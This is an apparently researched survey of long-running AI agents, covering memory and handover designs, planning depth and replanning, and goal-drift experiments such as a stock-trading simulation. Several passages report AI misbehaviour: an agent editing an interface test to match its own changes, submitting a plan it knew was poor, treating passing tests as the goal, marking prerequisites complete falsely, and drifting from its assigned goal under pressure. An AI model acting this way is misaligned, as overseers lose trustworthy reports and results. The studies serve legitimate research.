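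*MemGPT* (Packer and colleagues, 2023) treated the context window like a computer's main memory, which is small and fast, and an outside store like its disk. The prompt contained fixed instructions, a small area of notes that the model could edit, and the recent messages. When the prompt was nearly full, the harness added a warning so that the model could save important facts. When the prompt was full, the harness moved older messages out and left a summary in their place. Unlike compaction alone, MemGPT kept the original messages in a searchable store. The model could call a function to bring them back a page at a time, but only if it first detected that something was missing.

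### Links, skills and trees

Later designs add structure to the store. *A-Mem* (Xu et al., 2025) has a model link each new note to related older ones, so that finding one note also brings up its neighbours. In the migration, finding the notes on date parsing could also bring up the interface rule if they were linked, even though the two share few words. But the model would have to identify the connection when it wrote the notes.

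A skill library stores procedures instead of facts. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, saved programs that had worked and reused them in later tasks. The migration agent could save a tested script for converting one file and run it on the next.

*Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) presents MAGE, which arranges an agent's history as a two-layer tree. The bottom layer records every action and its result, and the top layer summarizes stretches of work. At each step the model receives the summaries along the path to its current position, the raw steps since the last summary, and hints about branches it has already tried, including why they failed. Each summary carries a step number, so the agent can go back to the point where a failed subgoal began. If the agent has tried two ways of converting a shared function, the tree shows both as branches from the same point.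 A store that groups notes by meaning would not show where in the task each attempt was made.

A system can also keep the complete record and select what it needs later. Anthropic's managed service keeps a log of every event outside both the harness and the context window. The harness can fetch any part of this log, such as the events just before a particular action. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event.

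### Memory that interrupts the agent

All these designs can fail if nothing prompts the agent to check its stored information. Even information already in the context window can have no effect on the next action. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had a second model, the memory agent, run alongside the one doing the work and decide when to consult stored information.

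At every step, the memory agent reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own store of facts and past attempts. It updates the store, deleting entries that have become wrong. It then either writes a short reminder, which the working agent sees only in its next call, or writes nothing. The memory agent also keeps notes, which the working agent never sees, on progress and unresolved risks.

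On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45.9% of 85 tasks with these reminders and 37.6% without them, a difference of seven tasks. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 passed only two more tasks with the reminders. Opus 4.6 was the memory agent for both models, so Sonnet may have benefited partly from a stronger model's judgement.

A weak memory agent can make the model it assists perform worse. Wu and colleagues used an open model with 27 billion parameters, without extra training, to remind a larger open model. The larger model's average reward on another set of command-line tasks fell from 0.709 to 0.693. After they trained the memory agent on examples and then with reinforcement learning, the reward rose to 0.734. The trained version also raised the larger model's pass rate on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%.

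### A handover between sessions

Programming agents often rely on ordinary files. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, Anthropic's account from November 2025, compares them to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Compaction alone was not enough, because its summaries did not always give the next session clear instructions.

Anthropic's solution starts with a first session that prepares the project for later ones. In one example, the user asks for a copy of the chat website claude.ai. The first session expands this request into a list of more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat. It gives each feature a series of test steps and initially marks it as failing. The session also creates a progress file and a script that starts the website for testing, then saves the project in git, which keeps earlier versions of the files.

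Each later session works on one feature at a time. According to a summary of the same account, the session begins by reading the notes and running the start-up script. It tests the feature by operating a web browser as a user would, then saves the code in git and updates the progress file. The feature list is in JSON, a structured data format, because Anthropic found that models were less likely to overwrite or damage a JSON list than one in ordinary formatted text.

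The feature list shows what remains, so an agent starting a new session has less reason to conclude that the work is finished just because much of it is done. The progress file can record the reasons for choices that are not obvious from the code. The agent can use Git to compare versions and undo a bad change, and it can run the tests to check whether the notes still match the software.

For the library migration, the list would contain sixty files, all marked unconverted at the start. The interface rule needs a different kind of entry, because the interface is already intact when work begins. A suitable entry would be a test that compares every public function with the original version and must pass in every session. The team should keep this test where the agent cannot edit it, since an agent that changes the interface might also change the test to match.

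### Later accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for a project lasting several days, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts the properties of the Big Bang's afterglow. An instruction file held the goal and the plan, and Claude could revise it as it worked. A separate progress file recorded completed tasks, accuracy figures, known limitations, and which approaches had failed and why. Mishra-Sharma warns that without a record of the failures, later sessions will repeat them.

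The agent's results eventually matched those of CLASS, an established program for the same calculation, to within 1% across various outputs. For a while the agent tested only one set of physical parameters, so a progress entry could record a success that did not hold for others. The finished program was not accurate enough everywhere for routine scientific use. Mishra-Sharma did not repeat the project without the files, so the account shows that the arrangement can work but not how much the files contributed.

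Good handover files also make context resets possible. In a reset, the harness clears the whole context window and a fresh agent continues from the files. According to a later Anthropic account of building applications, the company had added resets for Sonnet 4.5 but dropped them with Opus 4.5, letting one session run with automatic compaction. Even without resets, its agents still exchanged plans and feedback through files.

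More recent products are also meant to maintain the store between jobs. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and revises the stored memories. The developer can let it make changes automatically or approve them first. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* recommends keeping one lasting conversation for each important piece of work, where preferences, old decisions and unfinished tasks can accumulate, but warns that this may cost more than starting a fresh one. Both documents describe intended benefits rather than controlled tests.

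### Why a notepad helped none of ten models

The strongest evidence against adding memory comes from Khanal and colleagues, who ran their 396 tasks both with and without a notepad. The model received the conversation history in both conditions. With the notepad, it could also call a tool to add a note, and the harness inserted all the notes into the system prompt at every turn.

On tasks that take people more than 30 minutes, the notepad did not improve any of the ten models' partial-credit scores. The average score fell from 0.60 to 0.55. Kimi K2.5 dropped from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral 24B from 0.71 to 0.58, while MiniMax M2.5 stayed at 0.88. Khanal and colleagues count six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but the dividing line is unclear, because they list a drop of 0.03 as harmful for GLM-4.5 Air and neutral for DeepSeek V3.

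The notepad was unlikely to help in this design because each task ran in a single session and the notes mostly repeated what was already in the history. Writing a note took one of a limited number of steps, and reading the notes used input tokens at every later step. If the limit of 120,000 input tokens covered all the calls in a run, re-sending 1,000 tokens of notes over 40 steps would use a third of it. The harness also did not select relevant notes.

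The result is therefore good evidence against giving an agent a growing notepad when its history still fits in the context. The study did not test whether notes help a new session that has lost that history, or whether retrieving only the relevant entries would work better. Khanal and colleagues limit their conclusion to "naive episodic memory" and suggest testing notes that expire or apply only to one subtask.

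### StuLife and recall across 1,284 tasks

External memory has a much clearer benefit when the history is too long for the context window. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) introduced StuLife, which simulates a student's term at college. Its tasks depend on one another, so an agent may need information from a lecture hundreds of tasks earlier.

In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the small model GPT-5.4 nano to test several harnesses on the full sequence of 1,284 tasks. A run typically takes 7,000 to 8,000 interactions. The benchmark grades 939 of the tasks, and 207 of those require information from more than 50 tasks earlier. The table shows the percentage of tasks with a perfect score.

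| Harness | All 939 graded tasks | 207 tasks with distant recall | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory between tasks | 52.5 | 24.8 | $4.40 |
| Code and subagents, history copied by hand | 63.3 | 38.5 | $13.80 |
| Letta/MemGPT, less searching | 71.0 | 61.5 | $45.10 |
| Letta/MemGPT, more searching | 72.8 | 66.6 | $93.80 |
| JAZ, full history available to code | 74.1 | 72.5 | $15.60 |

In JAZ, the researchers' own harness, an agent whose context is nearly full starts a successor and passes on the complete history as a variable in a programming environment. The successor can search this history by writing code, without having to read it. Letta, a harness built on the MemGPT design, gives the agent a ready-made search tool instead.

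JAZ's advantage over Letta comes entirely from distant recall. On the other 732 graded tasks, the figures imply that JAZ passed about 75%, as did Letta with more searching, compared with 60% for the agent without memory.

For example, one exam question near the end of the sequence was about a fictional procedure from a lecture 291 tasks earlier. In one JAZ run, the agent had already handed over its work 65 times, but it found the lecture with a single search and answered correctly. JAZ answered the question correctly in 5 of 6 runs and Letta in 4 of 12. Letta's search tool returned the exam question itself and messages about procedures with similar names.

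The agents that had to copy their history by hand failed the question in all 12 runs. Their original instructions were to keep a history and search it for exam questions. Each agent also had to copy those instructions to its successor, and after several handovers the instructions were missing or badly degraded. In nearly every run, the agents eventually stopped keeping a history. A handover is much safer if ordinary code passes on the original text instead of the model retyping it.

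StuLife makes searchable memory easier to use in one respect, because each exam question includes the name of the relevant procedure and the agent has instructions to look up the lectures. When a test unrelated to the interface rule fails during the migration, the agent has neither a mention of the rule nor an instruction to look it up.

### AgenticSTS and lessons from earlier games

*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory in the card game Slay the Spire 2, where one run requires hundreds of decisions. The harness writes a new prompt for each strategic decision, typically with about 5,000 tokens of game information, and leaves out the transcript of earlier decisions. The prompt has five separate parts: fixed instructions, the current state and legal actions, relevant game rules, summaries of earlier games, and strategic advice for particular situations, which the paper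 calls skills.

Without skills or summaries of earlier games, the agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro won 3 of 10 games with a basic prompt and 4 of 10 with a fuller one. With skills, it won 6 of 10, whether people had written the skills or the system had filled in templates. Adding the summaries to the skills did not change that result. These samples are too small to establish that skills helped. If skills had no effect, a difference at least as large as that between 3 and 6 wins would still occur about 37% of the time.

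The experiment mainly tests whether lessons from earlier games help in later ones. Within a game, the current state already shows the agent's cards, health and position, which record much of its progress. The agent could win without a transcript, even when it also had no skills or summaries.

Cheng and colleagues also ran two public agents that resend a growing transcript, using the same model for strategic decisions. Neither won any of its five games, and one run's prompt reached about 500,000 tokens. The harnesses differed in other ways and one agent often attempted invalid moves, so these results do not show that the transcripts caused the losses. The researchers leave a matched comparison to future work.

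### Irrelevant and outdated entries

An accurate stored entry can still make an agent perform worse. Cheng and colleagues gave other models the skills and summaries they had developed with Gemini. Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9 out of 100, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Each average covers only five games, and neither model won any. Still, the opposite results are a reason to retest a memory store before using it with a new model.

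Wu and colleagues measured the effect of showing the model too much by testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 278 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench, where the agent must follow a company's policies. The table gives the percentage of conversations it handled successfully. Mem0 is a general-purpose memory product that retrieves stored entries by searching.

| What the working agent received | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All conversations |
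|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 68.0 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 55.0 |
| The whole store at every step | 74.0 | 52.6 | 57.9 | 58.6 |
| Mem0 search results | 68.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| Advice from a second model with no store | 62.0 | 54.4 | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Reminders only when the memory agent chose | 78.0 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 61.2 |
| A reminder at every step | 72.0 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 61.5 |

Showing the agent the whole store lowered the success rate by 2.6 points compared with selective reminders, or about seven conversations. This suggests that irrelevant entries distract the agent, though each conversation ran only once. The evidence for staying silent at some steps is weaker, since a reminder at every step did just as well overall. Advice without any store did almost as well, so much of the improvement may have come from a second opinion rather than from memory. But that advice lowered the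 score on airline conversations, where selective reminders helped most.

Outdated entries cause a different problem because they look relevant. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of changing values and asked only for the latest ones. The correct values came just before the question, but accuracy fell towards zero as the number of earlier values grew. The models tended to answer with outdated values, and telling them to ignore earlier input helped little. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows why adding a correction to a file may not work if the error is still there.

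In the migration, a progress file might record ten successive locations for the same function. A search for its name would return all ten, and nine would be out of date. It is safer for the agent to overwrite a single record of the current state and keep a separate history of how the work got there. The agent should also check the current record against the code files, since another session or a person may have changed them.

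The harness can also screen entries before storing them. Cheng and colleagues' system proposes new skills after lost battles and tries each one in three repeated samples. It accepts a skill only if at least two samples improve and none gets worse, then checks whether the skill duplicates an existing one. Most candidates fail or are merged with existing skills.

### What must persist and when it must surface

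Every prompt should include the goal and its standing rules, because the agent may not know when to search for them. The agent also needs information about its progress at the start of each session and again before it reports that it has finished. At both points, tests or the state of the files are better evidence of progress than a claim from an earlier session.

Notes should include the reasons for decisions. If a note records only that the team kept an awkward function name, the agent may dismiss the choice as an oversight. It is more likely to respect the choice if the note also records that customers' programs call the function. The note is useful when the agent is about to change that function, but during most other work it would only take up space in the context.

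A record of failed attempts helps the agent choose what to try next. A useful entry includes the conditions as well as the outcome, because a method that failed with one version of a component may work with another. In one Terminal-Bench task, Wu and colleagues' memory agent tracked repeated failures to edit a file and later reminded the working agent of a workaround.

Reminders matter most just before an action that is hard to reverse. In one airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the company's records showed an ordinary membership. The agent accepted the claim and paid compensation when it ran without reminders. In the run with reminders, it received one to rely on the verified record. Wu and colleagues found that successful reminders often came immediately before an action that would change something. In the migration, ordinary code could do the same by showing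 the agent the interface rule whenever it proposes an edit to a public function, before the harness applies the edit.

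## How far ahead to plan and when to revise

Even with the right information in its prompt, an agent can fail by looking too few steps ahead or by keeping a bad plan for too long. Planning depth is the number of future steps an agent considers before it acts. Persistence is how long it keeps a plan before reconsidering it. A car's navigation system plans the whole route but recalculates after every wrong turn, so its planning is deep but not persistent. A hiker who decides to walk north until reaching a river has planned only one step but may follow that plan for hours.

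### The cost of looking further ahead

An agent with b options at each step must compare b^d sequences to consider every possible plan of d steps. With ten options per step, that means 1,000 sequences for three steps, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would need one second for six steps and more than eleven days for twelve. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further in the same time. Considering only the three most promising options at each step would help far more, cutting the trillion sequences to 531,441, but the agent could then miss a good plan that begins with a step that looks unpromising.

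Many planning algorithms also give less weight to later rewards. They multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The weights of all the steps add up to the agent's effective horizon:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

The effective horizon is 10 steps at a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at 0.99 but 0.003% at 0.9, so an agent with the lower factor would practically ignore it.

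### Why an inaccurate world model favours shorter planning

To plan, an agent needs a world model, a way to predict the results of its actions. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when these predictions are inaccurate, planning further ahead can make an agent act worse, even when computation is unlimited.

In their analysis, the agent estimates its world model from n observations of each action in each situation. It then chooses the policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation, that looks best according to that estimate. Let H be the effective horizon over which the rewards really count and h the shorter one that the agent uses for planning. Their bound on the reward the agent loses, which holds with high probability, then simplifies to:

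loss ≤ R × [ (H − h) + 2h²ε ]

Here R is the largest possible reward in one step, and ε reflects the error in the world model. The first term is the loss from not looking far enough ahead, which falls as h grows. The second is the loss from trusting wrong predictions, which grows with the square of h. If ε were fixed at 0.01, the bound would be lowest at a horizon of 1/(4ε), or 25 steps. Four times as much data would halve ε and double that horizon to 50. In fact ε rises somewhat with h, because a longer horizon lets more policies look optimal, which gives errors in the data more chances to mislead the agent.

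Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and rewards that counted over an effective horizon of 100 steps. When the agent had 5 to 50 short recorded runs to learn from, the best discount factor for planning averaged less than 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps, and it rose with more data. In a separate test, the agent had an accurate world model but could sample only some of the possible futures. An intermediate planning depth always scored best, and the best depth rose as the number of samples grew from 5,000 to 100,000.

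A language model that writes a plan in words does not add up discounted rewards, so the formula can't be used to set how many steps ahead it should plan, but the underlying problem still applies. Chen and colleagues report that when agents plan by simulating the future, their predictions drift from what actually happens in the environment as the simulation gets longer. At the start of the library migration, an agent can predict fairly well what converting the first file will involve, but it knows little about what will have changed by the fiftieth. It therefore makes sense to plan the first few files in detail and the rest only in outline.

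### Four ways to plan

Agents built on language models use four main planning methods, often in combination.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan everything first | The goal, the known facts and assumptions about the rest | A full sequence of actions | One wrong assumption can invalidate all later steps |
| Decide step by step | The goal and what the agent has observed | The next action or a short segment | It takes many model calls and may lead into dead ends |
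| Search over alternatives | The current state, possible actions and a way to score them | The best-scoring option | The cost grows with depth, and the scores may be wrong |
| Break the goal into subgoals | The goal and what each part of it requires | A list or graph of smaller goals | A prerequisite may be missing or wrong |

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two methods. In one test, agents had to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected. Some agents guessed the unknown connections, planned the whole route and replanned when a move failed. Others relied only on connections they had seen.

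Both kinds of agent succeeded about equally often. The full-route planners made more failed moves and, without further information, saved few model calls. When they also received accurate hints, such as that one room was west of another 83% of the time, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the step-by-step agents. The step-by-step agents never received the hints, so the saving reflects the extra information as well as the method. One risk of the hints was that models translating the problem into a formal planning language often wrote likely connections down as facts.

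A compromise is to plan the whole task first and revise when problems appear. Huang and colleagues tried agents that began with full plans and switched to step-by-step planning after a set number of failures. When the model wrote its plans directly, this reduced failed moves and took about as many calls as full-route planning. *PreFlect* (2026) describes an agent that replans only when progress stalls or the plan becomes infeasible, and must first identify why the old plan no longer works. Chen and colleagues cite a study of data-related tasks in which full plans, revised when needed, were as accurate as step-by-step planning and used a third to a half as many tokens.

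Search is less common in agents, partly because many actions have consequences that the agent cannot undo. A harness can still search one step deep. In Triframe, which METR uses for some of its evaluations, several copies of the model propose the next action, others rate the proposals, and the harness executes only the highest-rated one. Deeper search needs a safe way to try actions. In the migration, git provides one, since the agent can convert a file in two ways, run the tests on both versions and discard the worse one.

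A system can also search over programs instead of individual actions. *GenePlan* (2026) uses a language model to evolve programs that each solve a whole class of planning problems. Across eight classes, its average score for plan quality was 0.91, where 1 would mean matching the reference plan every time. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, scored 0.93 with a 30-minute time limit. *GenePlan* used GPT-4o, an old model by current standards, but its results were much worse when the researchers removed meaningful names from the problem descriptions.

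### Goal graphs with explicit prerequisites

A list of subgoals gives one order of work but doesn't show which subgoals depend on which others. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, recommend storing these dependencies in a goal graph, which links each goal to the goals the agent must achieve first. In the game Minecraft, a diamond axe requires diamonds and sticks, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and the pickaxe requires iron ingots. Without such a graph, models often produce impossible steps, such as smelting a diamond instead of mining it.

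In the Minecraft test that Leung and colleagues describe, a language model built the graph by extracting goals, with their requirements and results, from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. The system merged duplicates and linked related goals. When the agent receives a task, the harness adds the relevant part of the graph to the prompt, and the model turns it into an ordered plan. If a step fails because something is missing, the agent can follow the links to find out how to get it, without replanning everything else. A stricter harness could also reject any action whose prerequisites are incomplete.

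The test used 66 tasks, with 30 runs of each. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded on the two hardest groups of tasks.

| Agent | Gold items | Diamond items |
|---|---|---|
| Goal graph, Llama 3.2-Vision | 72.3 | 66.1 |
| Goal graph, Gemma 3 | 72.2 | 31.7 |
| Best result without a goal graph, either model | 7.5 | 11.5 |

The improvement is very large, but Minecraft suits the method unusually well because its recipes are fixed and well documented. Both models are also far weaker than current frontier models, which may need less help with prerequisites. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from only one domain.

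A language model that confuses the order of steps can build a graph with the wrong order, so someone has to check it. The graphs also cannot contain loops, so repeated cycles of testing and fixing are hard to represent. Leung and colleagues consider the most dangerous failure to be marking a prerequisite as complete when it is not, because the agent then appears to follow the graph correctly while relying on a false record of its progress. They recommend requiring observed evidence that important goals are complete. In the migration, the graph could make publishing the new version depend on a passing interface test, and the harness could accept only the test's output as proof.

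### Planning inside the model and on planning tests

Models also do some planning internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, it had activated representations of words that could end that line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model ended the line with a different word.

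This is good evidence that a model can look several words ahead, but a line of verse is much shorter than an agent's task. An internal plan also disappears when the call ends, so an agent has good reason to write its plan down.

When they reason in writing, the best models now plan about as well as specialised software on standard tests. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports tests on 360 new tasks based on those of an international planning competition, with a program checking every solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner, and GPT-5 did about as well as the conventional planners. Earlier studies had found that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. The models' performance fell when the researchers replaced all meaningful names in the tasks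 with meaningless ones, though Gemini remained competitive.

In these tests, the task description gives all the rules and the full starting situation, and nothing unexpected happens while the plan is carried out. The migration agent, however, has to discover many of the relevant facts as it works. A high score on these tests therefore shows that a model can make a long plan, but not that it will recognise when to change one.

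### Bratman's case for settled intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that a rational agent should not constantly reopen its decisions. In 1988, he and his colleagues David Israel and Martha Pollack developed this idea into a design for artificial agents. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack explains that the central problem is the time deliberation takes. While an agent weighs its options, the world may change so much that its conclusion no longer applies.

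A settled intention reduces deliberation by ruling out options that conflict with it. Suppose the migration agent notices a third date-handling component while converting the twelfth file. If it has settled on the team's chosen component, it can ignore the alternative without a full comparison. Settled intentions also help coordination, because later steps and other people's plans can rely on them.

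An agent that filters its options in this way will sometimes miss a better one. Bratman and his colleagues accepted this because they expected the policy to work better overall. Their design also includes an override for options that appear important enough at first sight. For example, the agent should reconsider if it learns that the chosen component has a serious security flaw. Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal sets out when an agent may drop a goal, whereas Bratman's argument concerns when it should spend time considering whether to.

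### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested this idea in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes that appear and disappear. A bold agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff found that commitment could be an effective strategy. The figures below come from two later studies that repeated and extended their experiment.

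Pollack's version tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate, but the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest rate. The evidence was strongest at medium rates. The t statistic, which divides the difference between the two agents by its uncertainty, was 1.1 at the slowest rate, 7.0 at a rate of 20 and 0.7 at the fastest rate, 60.

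Pollack explains that in a slow world few new options appear, so an agent has enough time to consider them all. As the world speeds up, time spent deliberating hurts the agent's results more, and committing to a plan helps more. But in a very fast world, the agent can complete so few tasks that ignoring a good opportunity also hurts its results.

Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, also varied how long planning took. When it took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. When each plan took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most because it planned again before every move. The two studies measured the rate of change differently, so their numbers are not comparable. Together they suggest that frequent reconsideration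 helps when the world changes quickly and planning takes little time.

Schut and Wooldridge also built an agent that decided for itself when to reconsider. It divided the average distance to a random point on the grid by the number of new holes it expected to have appeared, and kept going only if its current target was closer than the result. With an average distance of 10 and two new holes expected, it would continue towards a hole 3 squares away but reconsider if the hole was 8 squares away. This agent did better than both others when planning took no time. When planning was slow, it was about as effective as the bold agent but needed fewer moves. However, Schut and Wooldridge told it how fast the world was changing, an advantage few real agents have.

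### When to repair a plan and when to replace it

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a rule for what an agent should do when it reconsiders its plan. The agent should repair the plan if the damage is shallow, make a new one if the damage is deep, and abandon the goal if even the best new plan is not worth carrying out.

The damage from a broken step depends on how many later steps rely on it. If the migration had sixty steps in a single chain, a problem at a random step would force the agent to recheck an average of 30.5 steps, including the broken one. With six independent chains of ten steps, the average would be 5.5, and with sixty independent steps it would be 1. An agent can therefore limit the damage by keeping the parts of a plan independent. In Tewari's theory, each repair also makes later changes harder, until a new plan becomes the better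 choice.

Tewari also considers what happens when language models reduce the effort of planning. If making a new plan took no effort, the only reason to keep the old one would be that others depend on it, which would leave only the coordination part of Bratman's argument. But the theory assumes that replanning always finds the best available plan, which a language model may not do. An agent's later sessions can also depend on a plan, since the notes, tests and half-converted files they inherit may make sense only as parts of it. Tewari checked the formulas numerically but did not test the rule on actual agents.

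Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, measured how much replanning disrupts existing arrangements. They took accepted travel itineraries and made one flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. A system that replanned the whole trip, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and a constraint solver, handled 97.0% of 500 cases correctly, and a conventional repair program handled 96.8%. Successful new plans changed an average of 6.6 bookings or activities, while successful repairs changed only one. Part of this gap arose because the replanning system was not designed to stay close to the original itinerary. When several things became unavailable at once, replanning with Gemini had the highest success rate, which is consistent with Tewari's claim that a new plan is better when the damage is deeper.

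### An agent that finished its to-do list

In one of METR's harness tests, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code kept to its plan for too long. It made a four-step plan, realised only at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. METR's researcher, guessing from this single run, suggests that the model may have a strong drive to tick items off a list and an aversion to unticking them.

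The agent kept to its plan much like a bold agent in Tileworld, but its task had not changed. Instead, it had discovered that the plan was poor. A bold agent saves time by not reconsidering its plan, but this agent had already recognised the problem, so it gained only an earlier finish by continuing. By Tewari's rule, it should have made a new plan if the likely improvement was worth the remaining effort.

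To-do lists are still useful because they keep unfinished work in view. But in the migration, the agent didn't find out whether its approach worked until the end of the list. It could have converted one difficult file and run all the tests before listing the other fifty-nine. If the approach had failed, it would have had only one file to redo.

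## Whether the goal itself stays fixed

The agent that finished its to-do list submitted poor work, but it was still working on the task METR had set. An agent can also drift and do good work towards a different goal. Goal drift is easy to confuse with a loss of competence because both leave the original goal unmet.

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep going until they have collected a required number of valid items, using a separate program to count them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many tasks that required 50 items, but only three out of nine in each condition that required 100. An agent can fail such a task without changing its goal, by submitting duplicates or stopping early.

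Suppose the agent in the library migration changes a public function despite the team's rule. It may have lost track of which functions are public, in which case a list of them would help. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* calls errors like this "binding drift", in which the agent still has its goal but applies it to the wrong object. Alternatively, the agent may have begun to treat passing the tests as its goal. It would then probably change the function even if it had the list.

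Researchers have no agreed way to distinguish acceptable adaptation from drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that agents on long tasks have to adapt their subgoals, which makes the distinction less clear.

### The stock-trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave an agent a choice between two goals that require opposite actions, so that its actions would show which one it was pursuing. The agent manages a stock portfolio for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its system prompt tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each stock suits only one of the goals. Each step represents one quarter, in which the agent receives new prices and can buy and sell.

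The pressure to drift comes from the agent's simulated environment. An agent with the emissions goal reads news about competitors' higher returns and emails from investors who want better performance. None of these messages contains an instruction to change its goal. If it drifts from the goal, it also receives articles praising the fund's strategy.

Let φ be the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that suit its assigned goal. The drift score compares a run under pressure with an undisturbed run:

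drift = φ(undisturbed) − φ(under pressure)

If the agent puts 80% of its money into suitable stocks when undisturbed and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. Negative results count as zero. A separate score measures drift through inaction, where the agent fails to sell stocks left over from an earlier goal.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. When the prompt gave only the goal of maximising profits, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt also told the agent that this was its only goal and to ignore emissions.

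The agents had more trouble when they had to switch goals. In this version, the prompt told them to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, as a means to reducing emissions later, and then to switch back. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted from the emissions goal, treating the means as the end, as also happens in organisations. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. In 240 runs, some longer than 100,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, though in the hardest setting it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

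### Copying the pattern in the context

To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, and drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They conclude that agents tend to copy the behaviour in their context, which resembles self-conditioning.

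They call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The nonsense test also measures competence more than aims. An agent that copies nonsense makes no trades, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any competing goal.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* offers a possible mechanism. In a programming model with 32 billion parameters, it identifies 122 attention heads whose output represents the next subgoal, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When the researchers transplanted this output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually wrote the same check in C++. The paper proposes that the model repeatedly rereads the task description, compares it with the progress visible in the text, and works on what remains, rather than carrying the subgoal forward from token to token. When the model was halfway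 through a subtask, changing what the heads read from the description redirected it to a different one.

If a model rebuilds its goal from the context in this way, a long record of an agent pursuing a different goal could distort what it rebuilds. The experiments used short programs and did not test this.

### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with newer models. They changed the score so that it described the portfolio at a single step, which lets an agent return to zero if it corrects itself:

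drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total money

The score runs from 0, for an agent holding only suitable stocks, to 1, for one holding only unsuitable stocks. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at practically 0 over 30 steps of pressure to abandon the profit goal.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. The system prompt still stated the original goal, but the context contained a long record of the agent working against it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally moved further from the goal over the next ten steps. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it fully. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

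In a harder test, GPT-4o mini first spent 32 steps on a temporary emissions goal, then ten more steps when it should have been pursuing profit. Of the models that then took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps, making it the only model that was resilient throughout the trading experiments.

Some of this drift may be incomplete work rather than a changed goal. Many models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including existing holdings. When the prompt left out this requirement, even GPT-5 mini failed to return fully to the goal, so an unclear instruction can produce the same score as a changed goal.

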